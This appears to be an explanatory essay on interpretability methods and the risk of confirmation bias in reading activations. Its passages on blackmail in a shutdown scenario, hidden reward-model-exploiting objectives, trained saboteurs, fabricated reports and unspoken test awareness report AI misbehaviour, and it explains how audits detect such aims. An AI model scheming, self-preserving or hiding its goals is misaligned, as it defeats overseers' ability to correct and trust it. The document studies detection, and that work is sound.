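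Another informal experiment added a reward for mentioning names and numbers that appear in the input. The descriptions became more accurate, and reconstruction did not get worse. But this fix rewards the verbalizer for agreeing with text the researcher already has, not for accurately describing what the model represents internally. It might even encourage the verbalizer to copy the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false claims in these descriptions confabulations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out claims about the input text and check them. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or details, and even false claims usually had some connection with the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, while reconstruction improved.

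The researchers found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both patterns held only on average, and the second was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated points.

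This advice is sensible, but a reader who expects "spider" may see that theme in descriptions that mention only insects and silk. Repetition can also mislead, because neighbouring tokens or layers can repeat the same error.

The tests also cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Researchers mainly want verbalizers to make claims about the model's thinking, which they cannot check this way. The verbalizer may be better or worse at these claims than at claims about the input.

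Some of the best evidence for the method comes from a case in which the researchers did not know the explanation beforehand. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected faulty training data and later found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

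The researchers knew which language the model would use, so they could have read the descriptions too generously. But they also automatically counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the right language and hardly mentioned the others, so generous reading is unlikely to explain the result.

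The researchers also tested whether editing a description changes the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 a couplet to complete whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely.

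Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model almost always chose an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description but left "odd" and "even" as they were. This made odd answers more common than a random change of the same kind did, which suggests that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

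### Did the target draw the conclusion?

A verbalizer can describe the contents of an activation correctly and then add an inference of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying limitation of their method. For the spider prompt, the activation might contain "animal", "webs" and "legs", and the verbalizer might infer "spider" from them even though the target model had not.

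The problem affects one of their main applications, detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested but does not say so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description indicated such suspicion. This flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. Checking 50 tokens per response makes false matches more likely, but the coding sessions suggest that they were rare.

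The researchers then rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, which should have made the model less suspicious that it was being tested. The descriptions then mentioned testing less often or equally often. But the rewriting also removed clues that the verbalizer could have used to infer testing on its own, so it would reduce such mentions whether the verbalizer was reading the activations or making its own inference.

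The researchers also kept the prompts unchanged and edited the activations, using a pattern they had found by comparing a prompt that mentioned testing with one that did not. The verbalizer mentioned testing more often when they added the pattern and less often when they subtracted it. This is better evidence that the verbalizer responds to the activations, but it does not show that the model had concluded it was in a test, since subtracting the pattern might have removed only a clue that it was.

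Activation oracles make the problem worse because they answer questions. Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on latent interpretation tuning by training oracles on a wide range of questions about activations. To address doubts about the method, they tested it on information that researchers had trained into a target model and that did not appear in the input. In one example, the target played a game in which it had to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the secret word from the target's activations just before the target replied.

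The oracles also recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into target models, although the oracles' own training had included no activations from such models. Reconstructing the prompt would not easily explain this. The result also suggests that the zero scores on the fantasy test need not apply to verbalizers with more varied training. But an oracle could still draw its own conclusion from what it reads. If the activations represented "leaves", "trunk" and "forest", it could infer "tree" even if the target did not represent that word. The inference would be harmless in this example, because the target was playing with that word, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether a model had put the clues together.

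Oracles remain unreliable in other ways. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), which Karvonen co-wrote, lists invented details and vague answers among the oracles' main problems. It adds that oracles are hard to evaluate because a correct answer may come from text the oracle has reconstructed. The researchers changed the training in four ways, including using activations from more layers, which made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. The paper also introduces AObench, a set of tests of oracle quality.

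A verbalizer can also take its answer from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues added wrong answers to the questions they asked verbalizers. After a passage about a New Zealand coin, they asked for the official currency and added that it must be the shekel. The verbalizer trained by latent interpretation tuning answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". When they suggested the forint more tentatively, it corrected the suggestion to the New Zealand dollar. Across the benchmark, such suggestions clearly reduced its accuracy.

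A researcher who expects a spider and asks "Is the model thinking of a spider?" may pass that expectation to the verbalizer and get it back as an apparent finding. Even a neutral question provides some cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and found that simply rewording the question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles also confidently invented reasons for the target model's behaviour, and these inventions were harder to spot because they fitted the question. The researchers therefore give more weight to a concept when it appears in an unprompted description than when it appears in an answer to a question.

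### Automated researchers and published answers

Language models can also design experiments and interpret the results, which gives them more ways to bring in knowledge of the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an automated researcher from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested whether it could reproduce six published studies. Each study had identified a circuit (the parts of a small language model that carry out a particular task) and explained what each part did.

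The best-known task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The parts of this circuit are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. For each part, the agent received example prompts and some initial results. It then proposed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and revised them, making an average of 14 tool calls before settling on an explanation. GPT-5, as the judge, matched each explanation with one of the descriptions in the original paper.

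The agent seemed competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and explained them in one step. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any results, it could list the heads and the published study's findings about them. GPT-5 also showed signs of familiarity with the study. An agent with this background can use the published findings to interpret its results, even if nobody gives it the answer.

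Claude did not say during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so its recognition was easy to miss. A researcher might also have taken its mistakes as proof that it was working from the evidence. On other tasks, Claude did not appear to remember the study but could guess a similar explanation from the prompts, so removing published papers from an agent's training data would not be enough to blind it.

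To find out how much Claude relied on the results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled versions of themselves:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

If Claude were only reciting the published study, more noise should make little difference to its accuracy. Its accuracy hardly changed at low levels of noise but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its performance. The results at lower levels are ambiguous, because Claude may have supplied missing information from memory, or the original pattern may still have been clear enough to read.

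Agreement with a published explanation is also an imperfect test of accuracy. One study had labelled an attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The researchers checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported the expected label would have scored better than one that noticed the discrepancy.

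The judge's task was also lenient, because the judge had to match every explanation with one of the published descriptions. For a circuit with only two descriptions, random matching would be right half the time. A judge that sees a single expected label and has to say whether an explanation fits it might be even more lenient, if it responds to suggestion as the verbalizer did with the shekel. But judging an explanation is a different task from describing an activation, so the shekel result is only indirect evidence about judges.

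Haklay and colleagues propose an evaluation that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. For each pair, the researchers separately swapped the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to and the weights that determine what it copies from them. They measured how much each swap changed the model's next-word probabilities:

distance between two heads = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they copy)

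They then checked whether the heads that the agent had grouped together were closer to each other than to the rest. For each head, a is its average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group:

silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means a head fits its group well, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group. On five of the tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts'.

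These scores do not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations, so an informed judge cannot inflate them. But they measure only how the agent groups the heads, and an agent could group every head correctly while giving each group the wrong function. An agent could also rely on memory. The experts' groups for the Mary and John circuit scored 0.21, so an agent that recalled them would get the same score without running an experiment.

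## Did readers of the Jacobian lens find only what they expected?

The Jacobian lens, which produced "spider" from the prompt about webs, is a good case for judging how much expectations can shape a prominent result. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that the words it finds belong to a "workspace", a small set of representations that many parts of a model can use for reasoning and for reporting on itself.

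The most important evidence is that when the researchers swapped one concept for another inside the model, the answer often changed to the one that fit the new concept. Readers' expectations could not cause that change, because it does not depend on anyone's reading of a word list. Expectations had more influence over the displayed examples, the explanations of surprising words and the choice of workspace layers. Attempts to repeat the work on open models have had mixed results, and some of the failures involve the swaps.

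### What the lens measures

The lens estimates what a model would become more likely to say if an activation changed slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over many texts and all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when a number in the earlier one changes by a tiny amount. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the average and apply the model's usual output step:

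lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h))

The "norm" step rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the largest shares form the word list. If J_ℓ left the activation unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

The list therefore contains words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many ordinary texts. Averaging separates concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts from those that only happen to affect the output in a particular text. But an activation can make the model more likely to say "spider" without the model using the idea of a spider to answer a question.

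The calculation of the Jacobian lens doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, but expectations may have affected which lens looked best. The researchers compared it with the tuned lens, which learns to predict a model's output from its earlier activations. On a two-step question with the answer "red" and the intermediate concept "Mars", the tuned lens listed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where the last layer is 100, and mostly skipped "Mars". The researchers considered this a fault, and they may be right. But judging a lens by whether it shows the expected intermediate concept favours any lens that shows people what they expect. Herman had the same fear about human evaluation in general.

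A test that didn't rely on a reader's interpretation supports their choice. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either of the other lenses.

### Examples chosen for display

Gurnee and colleagues show the lens identifying a face made of typed characters, a bug in some code and the function of a protein from its amino acid sequence. They chose which prompts and positions to display, and anyone who knows what the protein does can easily pick out the words that fit. They describe readable lists of words as typical of the middle layers but have not measured how often the lists make no sense, so the examples don't establish how often the lens succeeds.

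Each entry in a list is a single token, so readers sometimes have to complete a word themselves. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. At one position, the top entries were "black" and "ext". A reader who knows the story will think of "blackmail" and "extortion", but one who doesn't might think of "blackout" and "extra".

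The researchers checked this reading with a second lens that uses about 12,700 whole words, and it gave "blackmail" at the same position. However, the second lens also ranked a few words highly in many texts where they seemed irrelevant, and the researchers filtered those words out. Filtering them out should reduce false matches, but the reader's expectations can also influence which words are judged irrelevant.

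Examples with a built-in comparison are more convincing. In one, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and then says that the pain is gone. At the same word in the second statement, the lens listed "safely" and "safe" for the normal dose but "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the lens listed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. A reader's expectation that the model will worry about an overdose can't explain why the lists differ, though it might lead the reader to read too much into any one list.

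### Concepts fixed in advance

Naming the concept before looking removes the freedom to decide afterwards which words fit. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, including two-step facts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings, each with an intermediate concept that is a single token. They chose one position to read in each prompt, and counted how often the concept appeared near the top of the list:

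pass@k = intermediate concepts found in the top k at any layer ÷ all intermediate concepts

They combined the results for different values of k into one score, which would be 1 if the lens always ranked the concept first. The Jacobian lens had the best score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and word associations, and substantial on the other four.

This is the paper's clearest protection against selective reading, because nobody has to judge whether a list fits. But the score counts only successes. With the top ten words at each of 25 layers, a concept has up to 250 places to appear, and the score does not show how often an unrelated concept would appear in at least one of them. The Jacobian lens scores higher than the logit lens, but it could also produce more false matches.

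Another experiment includes such a baseline. The researchers asked models to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on something else, such as citrus fruits, and the lens listed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When the prompt gave no such instruction, the target concept almost never reached the top of a list at any layer or position, so chance matches of this kind are evidently rare.

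The lists would still be easy to misread. The target reached the top almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to think about it. Someone who expected the model to obey would take "orange" as proof that it had, even though mentioning oranges might have been enough to put the word there.

Related words are harder to rule out than unrelated ones. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", the lens's lists contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared in the lens's lists after the first few words. This makes it more plausible that "webs" alone could bring up "spider". Choosing the word to look for in advance does not rule this out.

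The same method may also overstate what an auditor could discover. In one experiment, the researchers used the lens to read a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in the scoring systems used in AI training, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared in the lens's top 25 entries on ordinary prompts, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Neither appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice them among more common entries such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

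### Swapping one concept for another

The swaps test whether a concept affects the answer. The researchers measure how much of each concept's lens direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else as it was:

new activation = h + V × (swapped c − c)

V holds the two directions and c the two amounts. For 50 two-step questions, the researchers chose the replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. The replacement determines the expected answer, and a swap succeeds only if that answer becomes the model's first choice, so readers have almost no room for interpretation. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Claude Opus 4.5, the same as the rate given earlier for Sonnet 4.5.

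A harder test used the same swap for several questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent together, as it should. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer came first in 76 (40%), or 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the activation. Stronger readings thus went with more effective swaps, which is encouraging for the readings. But countries had the strongest readings and numbers the weakest, so some of the relationship may come from differences between categories.

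Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he writes that he already suspected that models have a kind of working memory and so did not need much evidence. He found the swaps especially persuasive because he had no good simpler explanation for them.

The main alternative he considered is that a model has a general idea of "Frenchness". Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine "French" with "capital city" to get "Paris", without first identifying France. The directions for France and Paris would then overlap, and swapping "France" would work because it also swapped part of "Paris". If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should take effect at the same depth. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect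 about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

The researchers also represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply the same concept through different clues. They then split this representation into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 10–15% of the variance, but over 90 questions, swapping it produced the expected answer 61% of the time, against 28% for the remainder. Swapping the remainder produced the expected answer only 6% of the time when the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values. The lens seems to pick out the part of the representation that matters most for the answer.

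Swaps that changed more than a fact particularly impressed Nanda. Claude had planned to end a line of verse with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. In another test, the model had to repeat its last choice if that choice had made it happy and switch if it had made it sad. Exchanging the lens directions for repeating and switching reversed the model's choice in both cases.

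He also found evidence in arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 and then 49. Interventions, and concept directions estimated without the lens, pointed to the same layers. He was less convinced by experiments in which the model wrote a long response, including those on its awareness of being tested, because suppressing a word can change everything it writes afterwards.

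### Readings nobody had predicted

One reading especially impressed Nanda, and expectation can't explain it because nobody expected it. An automated auditor had let Opus 4.5 search for whatever interested it, then returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. At a position inside the fabricated results, the lens listed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". A prompt injection is text planted in a model's input to manipulate the model.

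Nanda writes that on first reading he "would not have thought of the hypothesis" that the model saw the results as a prompt injection. He thinks that if the lens could have led him to this hypothesis, that strongly supports using it to generate hypotheses. But the finding may not have surprised the researchers, because Anthropic had already discussed the case in its system card for Opus 4.5.

The words are specific and support one another, so it is reasonable to conclude that the model represented the results as fake. Gurnee and colleagues also state that this recognition led the model to leave the results out of its reply, but their account of the case includes no swap or removal that tests this. They may not have expected the reading, but they explained the model's behaviour after they knew what it had done.

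They handled another surprise more carefully. They told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. When they made it begin its reply by claiming to have detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant". They noticed that "elephant" was also near the top of the lens's list at a comma earlier in the prompt. This suggested that the model was reporting what was already in its workspace, so they injected directions for 100 other concepts, and the model reported the injected concept in most trials. These trials tested the idea on new cases, whatever first made them notice "elephant".

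The word "damn" is harder to interpret. It appeared in the lens's lists, along with "bridge", when the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 concepts, "damn" reached the top five in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. When the instruction was to think about the concept instead, neither ever appeared.

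The counts rule out a chance match, but "damn" could still be a response to the instruction rather than to a failure to obey it. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not separated these two explanations and call their interpretation speculative.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain's workspace inspired the paper, have been less cautious. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they propose looking for signs that the model monitors its own errors. They then cite "damn" as something similar, saying that it appeared after the model had failed to suppress a thought. The evidence fits the error monitoring they were hoping to find, but does not establish it.

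Nanda and two colleagues also found something unexpected in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes Chinese phrases. After a line of verse that looked like an ordinary sentence, the lens listed phrases meaning "what does it mean". The same phrases appeared after crossword clues, quotations and gibberish. Pushing activations away from these phrases made the model less likely to recognise puns and continue rhymes, though simply removing them had little effect. Nanda thinks the phrases may indicate an attempt to work out what kind of text the model is reading, but accepts that they may only indicate confusion, so even words that nobody predicted still have to be interpreted.

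### Did the method guarantee the result?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who studies theories of consciousness, makes a more general objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. The lens finds representations by their tendency to make a model say something, and the researchers then treat what the model says as evidence about those representations. Hoel argues that the prediction and the evidence can never really conflict, because both come from reportability, the capacity to put something into words. He mainly objects to using such results to suggest that Claude might be conscious, but his argument also applies to ordinary readings.

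The objection is strongest when the model soon says the word that the lens lists. In one experiment, the lens listed "Soccer" immediately before Sonnet 4.5 named soccer as the sport it had been thinking of. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the lens makes some relationship between its listed words and the model's later output likely. A reader who found "Soccer" there might just be seeing the answer the model was about to give.

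It is weaker for the spider question, where the model's answer changes from 8 to 6 and its output contains neither "spider" nor "ant". Other predictions could also have failed. In the Spanish experiment described earlier, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author Claude named but not the language in which it continued the text. If this result followed from the definition of the lens, it would have to hold in every model, but it has failed in smaller ones, as the next part shows.

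Hoel's criticism of the workspace's boundaries is harder to answer. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about layers 38 and 92 and treat later layers as preparation for output. They concede that "this judgment was somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition of the difference. The boundary determines which lists count as silent reasoning, and leaving out the lists that most resemble the output makes the rest look more independent of it.

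The start of the workspace has better support, partly thanks to Dehaene and Naccache. Their theory predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly, and in a first draft they objected that the paper had not shown this. They proposed varying the strength of the model's inputs and checking whether its activations jumped from one state to another. The Anthropic team then blended the input numbers for two countries in different proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend, but from around layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

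The researchers measured this without the lens, so the result does not depend on how anyone read the lists. Outsiders had stated the prediction before seeing the result, though they had a stake in the theory. Hoel also thinks the result shows only that a model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input, which would be unsurprising.

Another of their suggestions shows how easily a reader could mistake the purpose of a correctly identified concept. The Anthropic team gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say it under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but when asked for a different one, the model said "France" about five times as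 often. Someone who saw "France" in the list for an early layer would probably assume that the model was preparing to say it, when the model might need the concept to avoid saying it.

### Repeating the work on open models

Nanda's team tested the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over just 25 passages. They judged that the core claims held, but individual results varied.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
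|---|---|
| Translation and misspellings | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Swapping the concept that the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Word associations | Poor scores, but judged a success after inspecting examples |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

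The two-step result is the most damaging, because it is what Nanda's "Frenchness" explanation would predict. He suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. For rhymes and arithmetic, he suggests experimental error or a less capable model. These explanations are reasonable, but the team has not tested them, and similar ones could excuse almost any failure. Harder questions that Qwen can answer would be a fairer test.

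The verdict on word associations is more open to reader bias. The team's data allowed only one correct answer per prompt, so Nanda may be right that the score was too strict. But he already believed the main claim when he counted the test as a success, which he did after seeing in examples that relevant words ranked higher than others.

*JLence*, one person's reproduction on smaller Qwen and Gemma models, includes a reading that goes beyond the lens's ranked lists. It tests the models on the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma 2 9B, the lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" just below it, while the logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. *JLence* presents this as the model's route from the tower to France to Paris, but a list with "Paris" already above "France" does not show that France came first. The smallest model's lists fit that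 route better, since "France" ranked first at layer 6 and "Paris" was close to the top from layer 7.

The reproduction also shows that a successful swap can be less specific than it looks. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency, as expected. The author then applied the same swap to a question about Germany, where the answer should not have changed. The probability of "Beijing" stayed at about 0.005 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but rose to 0.72 in Gemma 2 9B, so the swap seems to have replaced European countries in general. Wishful reading did not produce the changed answer, but it would have been a mistake to label the direction "France".

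The claim that some tasks bypass the workspace also failed to replicate. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model continue the text in French as well as name French as the language. In Gemma, removing the main lens directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing random directions reduced it by 32%. The author counts five of the six main findings as reproduced and attributes this failure to smaller models and a simpler method of removal. Nobody has reviewed the work, and its author rebuilt the method from a description, so it can't show that the Claude results are wrong. But it suggests that readers should not assume those results apply to other models.

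The three-part division of layers has also been hard to reproduce. Nanda's team found four or five bands in Qwen, and they were less distinct. Hoel cites someone else's analysis of several open models that shows no sharp division, though he cautions that it is not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues themselves report more gradual transitions in some models, and say that sampling only some of the layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

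### Which claims depend on the reader?

Reader bias is least likely to explain the finding that Claude models often use an intermediate concept to answer two-step questions. The evidence is that swapping directions changed the models' answers, and tests for overlap between the concept and the answer make the simplest alternative explanation unlikely. It is still unclear how specific the swapped directions are and how widely the result holds, and more careful reading would not resolve either question. The ranks of concepts fixed in advance are also fairly reliable measurements, but they cannot show whether the model inferred "spider" or just associated it with "webs".

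Claims about what a word represents in the model are the most open to reader bias, such as reading "damn" as a reaction to failure or "injection" as the reason for an evasive reply. The placement of the workspace's end is similarly open to bias, because the researchers chose that boundary after seeing the results. Nanda thought the workspace idea had made useful predictions, but warned that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis.

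He also expects many false positives in practice, some from the lens and some from people misinterpreting it, and would like data on how often they occur. Until those data exist, he recommends using the lens early in an investigation to suggest explanations, and treating a suspicious list as some evidence but not proof.

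## How can a reading be blinded?

Blinding a reading means withholding any information that could lead the reader to expect a particular result. For the spider prompt, this includes the prompt, the intended answer, and whether a word list came from that prompt or another one. Blinded readings could provide the data Nanda wanted on how often the Jacobian lens gives false positives.

Researchers already use several kinds of blinded tests. In these tests, people can often see a real pattern in what activates a sparse-autoencoder feature, and auditors can sometimes discover what someone else has secretly trained into a model. But some of the blinded readers were the researchers themselves, and models with secretly trained behaviors are probably easier to read than ordinary ones.

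### What to withhold, and from whom

A study of activations involves several jobs, and one person often does them all. Each job calls for withholding something different.

| Job | What to withhold | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing layers and positions | The readouts from the test prompts | Picking the places where "spider" happens to appear |
| Labelling or describing readouts | The prompt and the intended answer | Seeing a spider in "web" and "legs" |
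| Scoring descriptions against the answers | Which model, method or condition each description came from | Marking the favoured condition generously |
| Analysing the scores | Which set of scores belongs to which condition | Changing the rules until the expected difference appears |

The person who chooses the layers usually has to know the task, so hiding the answer from them is impractical. Instead, they can choose the layers using other prompts and never see the test readouts.

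### Rating features without knowing their source

In an early example from Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested whether the features of a small language model were easier to interpret than its neurons. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 features and neurons. The rubric gave up to 14 points for his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the words the feature made more likely. The median feature range scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not form a hypothesis about it.

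The difference is large, but the blinding was limited. Jermyn had helped write the rubric, and the account of his ratings calls him "blinded" without specifying what was hidden from him, presumably whether each item was a feature or a neuron. He may have been able to tell anyway, because neurons often respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in the model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean. Recognising such a neuron would break the blinding, but a low score could still be fair, because responding to unrelated text makes a neuron hard to interpret.

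The team also used Claude as a scorer. Claude first wrote an explanation of each feature from examples. In a separate step, it received only the explanation and judged whether the feature would make particular words more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other comparisons in the same work were not blinded. The researchers trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and could make little sense of its features, apart from those that responded to single tokens. They knew which model was shuffled when they judged the features. Heap and colleagues later found that automated scores often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones. That is a good reason to repeat the comparison with features from both models in random order and their source hidden.

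Using a program as the scorer doesn't remove human judgement either. Bricken and colleagues wrote one that recognised DNA sequences as strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and compared its output with a feature that seemed to respond to DNA. They checked a sample of the disagreements and concluded that the feature was right in all but two. They had good grounds, since the program missed "TGG AGT" just because it contains a space. But the people who settled the disagreements knew which answer would support their claim.

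### Finding the intruder

In an intruder test, the reader looks for the item that doesn't belong. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) to evaluate topic models, which group the words in a collection of documents into topics. Readers saw the main words of a topic with one intruder mixed in. "Apple" is easy to spot among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow", but if a topic's own words have little in common, the reader can only guess. The topic models that best predicted new text often did worse on this test, so the usual measure of quality was a poor guide to what people could understand.

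Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to sparse autoencoders. The reader sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 features from a small language model, human readers averaged 65%, and 78% when the four passages activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

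These readers were Paulo and Belrose themselves. This matters less than it would for ratings, because they didn't know which passage was the intruder, and wanting the features to be interpretable would not help them find it. Leniency has no effect on the score either, because the reader has to pick exactly one passage.

The test has weaknesses too. Paulo and Belrose highlighted the words that activated the feature in the four genuine passages, and random words in the intruder. A reader might spot the intruder because its highlighting looks arbitrary, without understanding what the other passages have in common. People could likewise rule out an image in the corn-detector example without knowing what the feature detected. The test also shows only that the genuine passages share something. The feature in a random network that responded to "Stark" would probably pass easily, so a good score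 can't confirm a label such as "spiders".

The pass mark also affects how many features pass by luck. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports intruder tests on 141 features of Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Each feature had between 24 and 54 trials. Under a lenient rule, beating guessing at p < 0.05, 61 features passed, but about seven would pass by luck if none had a recognisable pattern. The researchers instead required at least half of the answers to be correct. Someone guessing would achieve this with a probability of about 0.001 or less, so the expected number of lucky passes among the 141 features is below one.

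### Searching for a planted secret

Auditing games, unlike intruder tests, require readers to discover something specific. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had the same kind of hidden aim as the one in the banana bread example, to exploit supposed biases in scoring systems. Three of the four teams discovered this aim, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the result does not show how much the activations contributed.

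People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. More recent audits therefore often use language-model agents, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

An audit should also include models with nothing to find, since an auditor who always reports a problem would never miss one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But two harmless models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still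 have a one-in-four chance of clearing both.

The largest of these tests shows that the same evidence can look very different to someone who knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and succeeded if a judge decided that any of them described the planted behaviour.

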